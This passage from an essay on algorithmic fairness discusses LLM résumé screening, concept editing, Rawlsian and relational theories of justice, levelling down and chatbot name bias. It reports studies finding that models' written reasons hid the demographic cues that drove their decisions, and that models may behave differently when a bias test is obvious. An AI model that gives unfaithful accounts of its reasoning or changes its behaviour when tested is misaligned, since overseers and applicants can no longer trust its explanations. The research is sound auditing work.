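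On the other side of this dispute, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for machines in some cases. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max. After one sensor failed, the aircraft's stability software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died on a Lion Air flight. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing explains little. Investigators had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Because engineers can inspect and redesign software in ways that nobody can with a brain, Günther and Kasirzadeh also hold them more responsible for how it behaves. Software has another advantage for an applicant, because an auditor can give a model the same file twice with one detail changed, whereas a recruiter would remember the first reading.

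### The reasons language models give

A language model will produce a fluent reason for almost any decision if someone asks for one. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it matches what led to the output.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés in versions that differed only in signs of race and gender, such as names and pronouns. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Every test included one of four instructions against bias. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked, and in a simple test they kept gaps in interview rates close to zero.

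Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the location and text about the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer would. With Meta's details, the three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small, a model whose weights anyone can download, grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers removed the passages about diversity. The racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to reason briefly before answering, but it came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

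One test of whether written reasoning reveals bias used a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the demographic signal changed. None of the reasoning for these résumés mentioned race or gender as a factor.

In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". Both outputs listed long IT experience and an engineering degree as strengths, and the résumé's format and the candidate's military background as concerns. The output for Williams treated the skills as transferable and recommended an interview, while the output for Baker cited the lack of experience at a modern technology company and recommended rejection. Someone who received only one output would find nothing wrong with it, because every point refers to something in the file.

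Some of the 63 decisions may have been so close that any small change would have tipped them. That would not explain why the overall gap favoured the same groups, or make the stated reasons any more faithful. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on tasks that a model can't do without working through the steps. But a model can screen a résumé without working through the steps, by reaching a verdict first and then writing a plausible case for it, as people often do.

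Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal calculations, using a method called affine concept editing:

1. They ran a model on invented scenarios involving people from different groups, and averaged its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) for each group.
2. They took the difference between two groups' averages, such as black and white, and rescaled it to get a direction *u* along which the groups differ.
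3. They found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. If one group's average position is 2 and the other's is 4, every file ends up at 3.

In the four open-weight models tested, this usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

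An employer should also worry that the edit can change how many candidates a model accepts. One model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 53.5% of candidates in the realistic setting before the edit and 67% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, and the edit moves both to a shared rate between the two, the overall rate changes by at most 6 points, so the edit must have changed something else too. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial model usually doesn't have. Even when it works, it doesn't tell a rejected applicant why she was turned down.

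*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking models to give reasons makes their decisions fairer. The study gave 18 models 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, hobbies and volunteering that hinted at ethnicity and gender. The study ran each test with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict. The request did not consistently reduce the disparities, and it may have increased them for some models and settings. The study did not test whether the explanations were faithful, but its results count against treating the request as a safeguard.

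### What can stand in for a stated reason

An applicant who can't rely on the model's own account needs something that she or an adviser can check. One option is a counterfactual test, in which the employer reruns her file with one detail changed. Suppose the model recommends her in 30 of 100 runs, but in 55 of 100 once the employer deletes her career break. The break made a large difference, whatever reason the model gave. Changing only her name would test for the influence of race or sex. The employer has to use its real instructions, company text and cutoff, because the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only with details like these. The test can detect only the influence of details that someone thinks to change. If it shows that a career break mattered, the employer must still justify counting the break at all.

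Nobody can repeat a decision without records, so the employer would have to keep the application as it arrived, the exact instructions, the version of the model, the order of the files and the output. Records from many cases can also reveal problems that a single case can't. Vredenburgh suggests that advocates who offer free help could collect complaints. Kyle Behm could not tell from his own rejections whether the test screened out people with his diagnosis, but an adviser who had heard from fifty people like him might have seen a pattern.

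Finally, the applicant needs a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. The reviewer should read the file before she sees the model's reasons, since the texts about Williams and Baker would each have seemed sensible alone. If one in twenty of the 950 rejected applicants appeals and each review takes ten minutes, the reviewer needs only about eight hours. The employer must also keep some interviews open for applicants who win their appeals, for example by filling only 45 of the 50 at first.

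These measures may be enough for a job interview. Vredenburgh is stricter about high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold things people are entitled to, such as welfare benefits. For these decisions, Vredenburgh would not allow an opaque method that leaves people no way to learn how to meet the rules.

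## Fair outcomes

An applicant can get a careful hearing, a truthful explanation and an appeal, and still be rejected because she never had the training the job requires. A reviewer can't give her that training. Her complaint is about who gets the chance to qualify, which is a matter of substantive justice.

### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

Suppose 500 of the employer's 1,000 applicants come from the east of a city and 500 from the west, and the two groups have equal natural ability. The job requires a training course. The colleges that teach it are in the east, so 40% of the eastern applicants have taken the course but only 10% of the western ones. That makes 200 qualified people from the east and 50 from the west. The employer has 50 places and no way to rank the 250, so it draws lots. On average, 40 places go to the east and 10 to the west.

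The lottery satisfies formal equality of opportunity, which requires selection by relevant qualifications alone. Each qualified applicant has a one-in-five chance wherever she lives. The lottery also does well on most fairness metrics. Nobody unqualified gets a place, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rate is 80% in both. It fails only demographic parity, since 8% of eastern applicants get a place and 2% of western applicants do.

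Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires more. People of similar ability and willingness should have similar prospects, whatever their starting position. But in this example, an able person from the east is four times as likely to get a place as an equally able person from the west. The principle doesn't require equal results for every pair of groups. The 40–10 split indicates unfairness only because the example assumes that both groups are equally able and equally willing to take the course. People often disagree about whether that assumption holds for real groups.

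The employer or the city could respond in several ways:

| Change | Places, east–west | Chance for a trained eastern applicant | Chance for a trained western applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–10 | 20% | 20% |
| Reserve half the places for the west | 25–25 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Drop the training requirement | 25–25 | 5% | 5% |
| Train 40% of western applicants too | 25–25 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Reserving places means holding each group to a different standard. It equalizes the groups' average chances, but it helps only the 50 western applicants who managed to take the course, not the other 450. Dropping the requirement gives all 1,000 applicants the same chance, but only 12 or 13 of the 50 people chosen would have the training, so the employer would have to train the rest or accept bad work.

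Better evidence helps only if the course certificate is a proxy for something else. If the job needs a steady hand, and the employer asks for the certificate because people who hold it tend to have steady hands, a practical test would admit capable people who never took the course. The split would then be close to even. For an electrician's job, a better test would only confirm that the same 250 people are qualified.

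Opening the course to the west equalizes both the chance to qualify and, among those who qualify, the chance of getting a place. It reduces a trained eastern applicant's chances exactly as much as reserved places would, but she can hardly call it unfair that more people can now do the job. However, it takes years, and one employer can't do it alone. Fair equality of opportunity therefore seems to require action by the city before it requires much of the firm.

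### Gabriel's Rawlsian theory

Rawls wrote his principles for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions fit together and share out rights, duties and the advantages of cooperation. It includes the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. Elsewhere, people are largely free to pursue their own aims. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has become part of this structure:

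1. Principles of distributive justice apply to the basic structure.
2. The basic structure consists of systems in which people and technology together produce stable practices.
3. AI now shapes some of these practices, including bail, welfare, credit and access to housing.
4. So the principles apply to AI where it has this role.

Rawls had two grounds for bringing an institution under his principles, and Gabriel thinks that these AI systems meet both. The first is background justice. Many separate bargains can add up to inequalities so large that some people must accept whatever the rich offer them. Society needs institutions that counteract this inequality, and a system that decides on credit or welfare can either help them or make the inequality worse. The second is a "profound and pervasive" impact on people's life chances, which a program has if it can end someone's food subsidy.

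The first of Gabriel's four demands is publicity, which requires that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds on which major institutions work. An organisation's private goals, such as cutting costs, are therefore not enough to justify an AI system in such institutions. Developers and deployers must also test their systems in advance and explain in nontechnical terms how well they perform.

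The basic liberties include freedom of conscience and the protections of the rule of law. Officials who apply a rule unevenly because of racial prejudice violate people's equal claim to these liberties, and Gabriel sees no reason to be more lenient with software that has inherited the prejudice. Rawls allowed the list of liberties to vary with a society's technology, so Gabriel suggests that it may now need to include a right to privacy that protects against invasive surveillance and manipulation.

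Fair equality of opportunity requires more than removing bias when decisions are made. If a public agency ran the lottery for the 50 places, it would also have to consider whether its systems could help offset the west's poor access to training.

The last demand comes from Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities in income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gabriel draws a lower and a higher standard from it. If the poorest claimants get an average of $100 a week from a benefits office, a new system that cut this to $95 would fail the lower standard, however efficient it was. One that raised it to $105 would meet the lower standard, but it would fail the higher one if another feasible design would have raised it to $112. Paying compensation afterwards doesn't fully meet the demand, because money may not restore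 the self-respect of someone the system treated as a suspect.

One objection is that Rawls's principles govern institutions, not single decisions. Rawls himself called the difference principle a macro principle. If every decision had to benefit the worst off as much as possible, an employer would have to interview the poorest applicants rather than the best qualified, which neither Rawls nor Gabriel proposes. Gabriel can answer that the principles apply to a standing practice, such as the rules by which a country's agencies grant benefits, and not to each use of the rules. This answer works well for welfare and perhaps for credit scoring, but less well for a single employer's shortlist, which has little effect on background justice. Gabriel holds that organisations outside the basic structure still have "duties of deployment", meaning that the technology they release must support just institutions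 and not subvert them.

The objection is stronger against the difference principle than against the other demands, because that principle assesses a whole scheme of institutions. A credit model that refuses many poor applicants could belong to the scheme that is best for the poor, if taxes on the lender's profits pay for their housing. Nobody could find that out by studying the model alone. It is also unclear who counts as worst off. Gabriel asks what an AI system does for the least advantaged member "of that system", but the poorest person who applies for a mortgage is usually better off than people who would never think of applying. The difference principle therefore seems more useful to a legislature choosing between designs for a public service than to an auditor assessing one model.

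Gabriel calls the theory preliminary and notes that, within it, treating individuals consistently may conflict with giving groups similar outcomes. Gabriel also considers extending the principles to search engines and recommendation systems but finds the case for doing so inconclusive. These systems affect people's lives profoundly, but it is less clear that background justice depends on them.

### Levelling down

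The difference principle permits a gap between groups if it helps the worst-off group, whereas a metric that requires equal rates does not. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that developers often satisfy such metrics by levelling down, either making every group worse off or bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served one.

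Cancer screening is one of their examples, but the numbers used here have been added. A majority group and a minority group each include 100 people with cancer, and a hospital can choose among four versions of its screening software.

| Version | Cancers found, majority | Cancers found, minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95 | 72 | 167 |
| Matched | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Rebalanced | 86 | 80 | 166 |
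| Minority first | 82 | 81 | 163 |

A hospital that cares only about the total will keep the current version, while one that wants the smallest gap will choose the matched version. The matched version misses 23 more cancers in the majority and finds no additional cancers in the minority.

Giving priority to the worst off avoids this. The strictest form of this approach is maximin. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a rule as fair under maximin if no available alternative would give the worst-off group a higher expected utility. Maximin selects the "minority first" version, which finds one more cancer in the minority than the rebalanced version does and four fewer in the majority. Prioritarianism, a milder form, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off but still counts benefits to everyone else. If each cancer found in the minority counts double,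 the rebalanced version scores higher, 246 to 244, and it stays ahead as long as the weight is below four.

Both views need a way of telling which group is worst off. If scans show one group's tumours less clearly, that group may remain worst off whatever a developer does, and following maximin will keep making the other group's results worse for tiny gains to the first. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead proposes maximizing the smallest relative improvement across groups, so that what counts is each group's progress from a baseline rather than its final position.

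The third approach is to guarantee a minimum. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a system to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. If the minimum is 80, the hospital can't keep the current version or use the matched one. It can choose either of the others, and the rebalanced version finds more cancers. Philosophers who defend such minimums are called sufficientarians. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), virtually all of them hold that policy must give priority to people below the threshold, and many add that people further below it should get more priority. Without that addition, a hospital could be judged to do well if it raised one group from 79 to 80 and left another at 40.

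The weakness of a minimum is that someone has to choose its level. If it is set at 70, the current version passes despite the gap of 23 cancers. Members of the minority might still reasonably ask why the hospital serves them so much worse when doing better would require little sacrifice. Giving priority to the worst off addresses that complaint. A minimum, however, is easier to write into a contract or regulation, and patients can understand it.

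Some egalitarians reject the levelling-down objection. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that they can do so without giving up or seriously revising their view. They could reply that equality is only one value among several, so the matched version could be better in one respect and much worse overall. They could also reply that equality is sometimes a duty about how to treat people. If a school organises a trip for its white pupils only and refuses to open it to the others, cancelling the trip gives nobody a day out, but it ends an insult to the excluded pupils. Neither reply justifies the hospital in missing 23 cancers.

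The objection also has less force when the number of places is fixed. Moving 15 places from the east to the west leaves some western applicants better off, so it isn't levelling down, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The employer would level down if it got equal rates by hiring ten people from each side and leaving 30 places empty.

### Green's substantive algorithmic fairness

Choosing between equality, priority and a minimum takes the available options as given. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that this narrow view makes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates seem impossible to resolve. Green calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it considers only the moment of decision. Some of its adherents choose calibration and say that courts should judge defendants on their risk alone, while others measure the trade-off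 between the metrics and look for a balance. Even with a perfect predictor, which would satisfy both metrics, courts would jail a larger share of black defendants if discrimination had left them with a higher risk of reoffending.

Green argues that the conflict is troubling when an oppressed group more often has the traits that count against people and the policy also punishes people who have those traits. Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics may be good enough. Otherwise, they look for reforms that would address the inequality, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

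Some of these reforms come before the decision and reduce the disparity itself. For bail, Green suggests better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which research has linked to less crime, and the repeal of criminal laws that served to subjugate minorities. Others come after the decision and make a bad score less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention before trial for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they observed no rise in reoffending. A court could also respond to high risk with practical support. The algorithms that fit this programme mostly do something other than score risk for judges. Green mentions software that helps people clear old criminal records, and predictions that direct support to people who need it.

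In the city with colleges only in the east, someone taking this approach would start with the colleges. They would also ask why so much depends on getting one of the 50 places, and whether people who haven't taken the course have another way to earn a decent living.

Whether Green's proposal escapes the impossibility result depends on which reforms succeed. If reforms before the decision made the groups' base rates equal, a risk score could satisfy all the metrics, but the theorem already allows for that case. Reforms after the decision leave the metrics in conflict but reduce the resulting harm. Green accepts that no one can satisfy every definition of fairness at once when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. So the proposal mostly changes the question from which metric a risk score should satisfy to what a court should do about risk. That is often the better question,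 but judges have to make some bail decisions before reforms such as new housing can be completed.

Replacing punishment with support also makes errors less harmful and changes which group they harm more, though the fairness metrics still conflict. In the earlier example of two groups of defendants with calibrated scores, group A had the higher false positive rate and group B the higher false negative rate. If a high score leads to jail, the errors harm group A more. If it leads to help with housing, they harm group B more, because a false positive does little damage while a false negative leaves someone without help.

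### How language models divide resources

People can argue about which of these principles to adopt. But when someone asks a language model to share out money or treatment without naming a principle, the model's training and the wording of the request determine which one it applies.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Each question put the respondent in the place of one of four people dividing ten items, usually pirates with a treasure. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket that she values at $73. Her share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total to her ($59). But if another pirate has the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which she values at $101, she would prefer his share. A division is envy-free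 if nobody prefers anyone else's share.

Models and people ranked the standards in the same order, but the models were stricter. They almost always accepted envy-free divisions. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, such as one under which envy would disappear if the other person gave up a single item. Most models accepted such shares much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. This strictness is a drawback because an envy-free division of indivisible items often doesn't exist. A substantial proportion of people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

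The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When the three could see only their own items and were asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could see everyone's items and valuations, they mostly checked for envy. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they thought mainly about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the answers also changed with the question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found a related effect. The divisions that models came up with themselves did not match people's preferences, but some models behaved very differently when choosing from a menu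 of divisions.

The pirates have no needs and no history, so these puzzles can't show how a model weighs severe need against equal shares. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 invented cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two defensible actions that served different values. Every model chose the action labelled "justice" in most of the cases that offered one (57% to 70%). Within that category, the models chose "equality" more often than need. But the study's "equality" concerns whether an expensive therapy takes up too much of a limited budget, so a model that refuses a drug on that ground may be controlling costs rather than treating patients equally. The study does show that the models gave little weight to greater need when it competed with other considerations.

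*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) examined another consideration, whether people are to blame for their need. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among people who had asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. In one set of appeals, a tenant can't pay the rent because he lost his job after months of weak sales, quit to look for something better, or missed shifts through drinking. On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choice had caused it, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as alcoholism. Within this last group, people who had begun to change, for instance by staying sober for 30 days, received $795 more than people who hadn't.

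Names had a much smaller effect, and its size depended on how obvious the test was. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and balancing the stories across groups. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102. The models may have recognised the obvious test, or learned from similar ones in training. Some of the increase may also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, and random variation can only raise such an average. Even so, an auditor who used only identical appeals would have concluded that most of the models had no bias.

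The models' treatment of blame resembles luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. It also resembles the judgements that surveys find among the Western public, though Lukk warns against mistaking agreement with those judgements for a theory of justice. If justice guarantees everyone a minimum, two tenants about to lose their homes have the same claim to help, whether the cause was a layoff or drinking. A charity that holds this view would have to write it into the model's instructions, and then check that the model follows it by testing it on varied, realistic appeals.

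## Equal standing and respect

Suppose the city opens its colleges to the west, and each side then gets 25 of the 50 places at the same pay. The employer also runs monitoring software, but only on the recruits from the west. It records their screens and flags long pauses. It never leads to a false accusation, and nobody uses its records to set pay or decide promotions. The two groups have equal shares of jobs, income and training. The western recruits still have a complaint, because their employer treats them as suspects and their colleagues know it.

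A defender of distributive justice can count privacy as a good and say that the western recruits have too little of it. By that standard, the employer could correct the injustice by monitoring everyone. Privacy would then be equal and the western recruits would no longer be insulted, but the employer would have more power over all 50 people than before. Some philosophers conclude that justice also concerns how people stand in relation to one another, and that even a fair distribution is not all that justice requires.

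### Young on structures and responsibility

Iris Marion Young argued that political philosophy had concentrated on who gets what and neglected the processes that determine this. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) applies this criticism to fairness metrics, most of which are standards for dividing something. For example, calibration concerns how a system allocates risk scores, and equalized odds concerns how it allocates errors.

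Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company has driven up the cost of housing. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and raise the rent, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm allocates with the company's help. Under public pressure, the company has built an equal opportunity metric into the algorithm. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Although the loans are allocated fairly, the company's effect on housing costs, which caused her trouble, hasn't changed, and she will probably end up deep in debt.

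This is a good argument against judging justice by the output of one algorithm, but a weaker one against distributive theories. A follower of Rawls can say that Mandy's city distributes housing and wealth unjustly, and so could Gabriel, whose theory starts from the basic structure of society. Distributive theories have more trouble with the question of who decides. If the company gave Mandy a flat out of kindness, she would have a home, but she would depend on its goodwill and have no more say over the city's housing than before.

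Young also argued that injustice can arise without anyone breaking a rule, against critics who think it needs a culprit. In Mandy's city, the landlord charges what others charge, and the company hires the staff it needs. On what Young called the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame for it. They meet this forward-looking responsibility by joining with others to reform the process, and someone who ignores it may deserve blame for that.

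How much a person or organisation should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the case of the rejected applicant with a gap in her work history, the developer has the power to change how its model treats such gaps for every employer that uses it. People who have benefited from unbroken careers are privileged, so they can more easily give time or money to reform. The applicant has a strong interest in change, and a trade union has the collective ability to organise it. Young recognised that the powerful often gain from leaving things as they are, so others usually have to press them. People in a weak position may be responsible for little more than organising that pressure.

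The model's weakness is that it doesn't set how much each responsible party must do, so a developer can acknowledge its share of responsibility and do almost nothing. Kasirzadeh argues more specifically that the few people who choose a fairness metric should assess whether it contributes to structural injustice. In Mandy's city, they would have to consider whether giving more people large loans would push house prices up further.

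### Relational equality and pretrial risk scores

Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 theory is more definite about what people need. It is a version of relational equality, the view that equality depends on whether people relate to one another as equals, not only on what each receives. It rules out domination, exploitation, marginalization and violence. It also requires that everyone have access to basic capabilities in three roles. As human beings, people need food, shelter and health care. As participants in the economy, they need a basic education and a free choice of occupation. As citizens, they need equal voting rights and freedom from stigma. They don't need equal amounts of everything. Being bad at cards, for example, is not an injustice, because a person's standing in society shouldn't depend on it.

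Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* illustrates the difference from distributive views with an algorithm that decides which homeless people in Los Angeles County get housing. A lottery would give them all the same chance, but the losers would still have no home. On this view, no selection method is good enough while there are too few homes. A lottery for the 50 jobs is easier to accept, as long as the losers can find other decent work.

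Zhang's main subject is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can relate as equals only if they have access to the basic capabilities.
2. Pretrial detention damages capabilities of all three kinds. Jails expose people to assault and disease. Detained defendants may lose their jobs, and they plead guilty almost three times as fast as others. Most can't vote in practice, although the law allows it, and detention carries a stigma even without a conviction.
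3. Where many people are already in jail, each further detention also harms the neighbours. It separates children from parents and breaks up the networks through which people find work.
4. Because of past and present injustice, these neighbourhoods are disproportionately black.
5. Releasing a defendant who then reoffends usually does less damage to anyone's capabilities, because most such offences are nonviolent.
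6. So if courts use risk scores at all, the scores of black defendants should be somewhat lower.

Zhang doesn't defend risk scores as such, and allows that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairest.

In Long's formula, the earlier values of −4 for a needless detention and −1 for a mistaken release gave a threshold of 80%. If a needless detention does more damage in one neighbourhood and counts as −6 there, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. But on Zhang's argument, correct detentions do damage too, since they also take parents away from children. If a correct detention counts as −2 rather than 0, the threshold becomes 6/(6 − 2 + 1), or 120%. No defendant's probability of reoffending can be that high, so the court should release even someone who is certain to reoffend. Zhang accepts this result for minor crimes.

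Premise 5 needs better support. Zhang cites Washington, D.C., where only 1% of defendants released before trial later committed a violent offence. But the courts had chosen to release those defendants. Lower scores would lead courts to release people they now detain, who may well be more dangerous on average. Their victims would often live in the same neighbourhoods, and physical safety is a basic capability. Zhang agrees that the extra releases must stop before they noticeably reduce people's safety.

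There is also a gap between premises 3 and 6. The harm to neighbours depends on where a defendant lives, but lower scores for black defendants would help a black defendant from a wealthy suburb and not a white one from a street where a third of families have someone in jail. Zhang says that the details should depend on each city's incarceration rates and that the argument may extend to other communities. Adjusting scores by neighbourhood would fit most of the argument better, except for the part about stigma, because the public association of blackness with crime affects black people wherever they live.

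### What a designer could measure

Anderson's list gives theories of equal standing some practical use, although a designer cannot calculate respect the way they can calculate a false positive rate. A court service could find out how many defendants lost a job or a home, or missed an election, because of detention. It could then compare neighbourhoods and estimate how the figures would change under a different threshold.

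Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, propose judging an algorithm by whether its use worsens or eases existing racial stratification. One of their examples is a hiring algorithm that considers how far applicants live from work, because longer distances correlate with worse performance. If members of one racial group tend to live further away, fewer of them will get jobs. An employer could measure this effect by running its model with and without distance. Suppose black applicants get 12 of the 50 interviews when the model ignores distance and 7 when it doesn't. Including distance would then take opportunities from a group that already has fewer, even if the model's error rates were equal across groups.

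The same approach gives a reason to object to some accurate prices. Kassam and Marino discuss Cathy O'Neil's example of a worker with low pay and unpredictable shifts who regularly has to drive through unsafe areas. An insurer that tracks her car will charge her more. Even if she does cost the insurer more, the higher premium makes her poorer, and in the United States such costs fall disproportionately on black drivers.

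These comparisons capture only the direct effects. Five interviews at one firm won't measurably change any statistic about racial inequality in a city, so a designer has to estimate their indirect effects. That estimate will be rough, as is an employer's estimate of who would have done the job well.

The monitored recruits' complaint rests on a different kind of evidence: the software's settings show whom it watches, and that alone establishes the complaint. An auditor could also look for changes in behaviour. Zhang describes a surveillance system that is equally accurate for black and white people but wrongly marks more of the black people as criminals. Black people who know this may worry and change their movements to avoid the system before it has flagged any of them. Interviews could reveal that harm, which error rates miss because they count only the flags.

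No survey can settle whether the monitoring is demeaning, though. If the western recruits got used to it and stopped minding, their employer would still be singling them out for suspicion.

### Harm without allocation

Systems that allocate nothing can still do representational harm by demeaning or erasing a group. Kassam and Marino cite Safiya Umoja Noble's finding that Google returned pornography for searches for "Black girls" but innocuous images for "white girls". Nobody lost a job or a loan through the search itself, but everyone who saw the results, Black girls included, learned from them how others regard Black girls.

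*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives an example closer to erasure. In 2023 a blogger wrote about group selfies of an imaginary time traveller, made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans and Japanese warriors beamed at the camera like modern Americans, and Aztecs smiled beside Spanish conquistadors. The pictures replace other cultures' ways of showing feeling with one American habit and make a conquest look friendly, even though they don't insult anyone in an obvious way.

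Kay and colleagues connect such harms to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge or in their ability to understand and explain their own lives. Testimonial injustice, the first of Fricker's two kinds, occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice against her identity. Kay and colleagues' example is Flint, Michigan, where the authorities repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water until researchers found alarming levels of lead. The second kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of a group's experience. Where few people understand that gender can vary, for instance, transgender people have trouble explaining themselves to doctors and employers.

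Kay and colleagues argue that software can lead to such wrongs, even though it has no prejudices in the ordinary sense, because people give it too much credit at the expense of those it contradicts. They cite a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole because of a COMPAS score and stayed in prison even after he gave officials evidence for his case. The injustice lay in the officials' readiness to believe the score over him.

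They distinguish four forms of epistemic injustice in generative AI:

| Form | What happens | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data | ChatGPT wrote that grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were paid actors | Detecting such claims on a large scale |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit others | Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making racist images with Microsoft's image generator | Watermarks and automated fact-checking |
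| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the understanding to portray a group properly | The smiling Aztecs | Using AI to help develop and spread better concepts |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike in Turkish than in Kurdish | Sharing high-quality AI more equally |

Some of these examples fit Fricker's definitions poorly. The claim about Parkland comes from a 2023 test in which the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write 100 false stories. It wrote 80 of them when running on GPT-3.5 and all 100 on GPT-4. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a simulation. Conspiracy theorists also attacked the Parkland families because the families wanted stricter gun laws, whereas Fricker defines testimonial injustice as coming from prejudice against a person's identity. The story still wrongs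 the families, but calling every harmful falsehood a testimonial injustice makes the concept less useful.

The airstrike example raises a different doubt. A Turkish speaker who gets a lower death toll lacks a fact that a Kurdish speaker has, rather than a concept for understanding her own life. That looks like an unequal distribution of information, so a distributive theory can explain much of what is wrong with it. But such a theory would not account for the effect on the dead and their relatives, whose account of the attack loses credibility among the people who most need to hear it.

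### Names and chatbots

Chatbots can also treat their own users unequally. A user normally sees only her own answers, so she can't tell whether someone else would have got better ones. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested for unequal treatment by changing the user's name. ChatGPT can remember names, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers had six models answer the same requests for users with different names, using 1.1 million English requests from paying users as well as requests from public collections of chats. The names suggested a man or a woman who was Asian, black, Hispanic or white.

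A language model then compared pairs of answers. For gender, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype, without being told who had received which. In one request, a user asked for project ideas in "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man might count as a harmful stereotype.

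Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some pairs will look sexist by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype, with education for the man and engineering for the woman, from the share that fit it. If both sexes get engineering half the time, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, for a net score of zero. If men get engineering 60% of the time and women 40%, then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs fit the stereotype and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% reverse it. The net score is 20%, which equals the gap between men's and women's chances of getting engineering.

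Across ordinary requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers, seems to have greatly reduced these rates, which were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before it. Rates were generally lower for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, but slightly higher in travel. The study found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of answers, including their accuracy and clarity.

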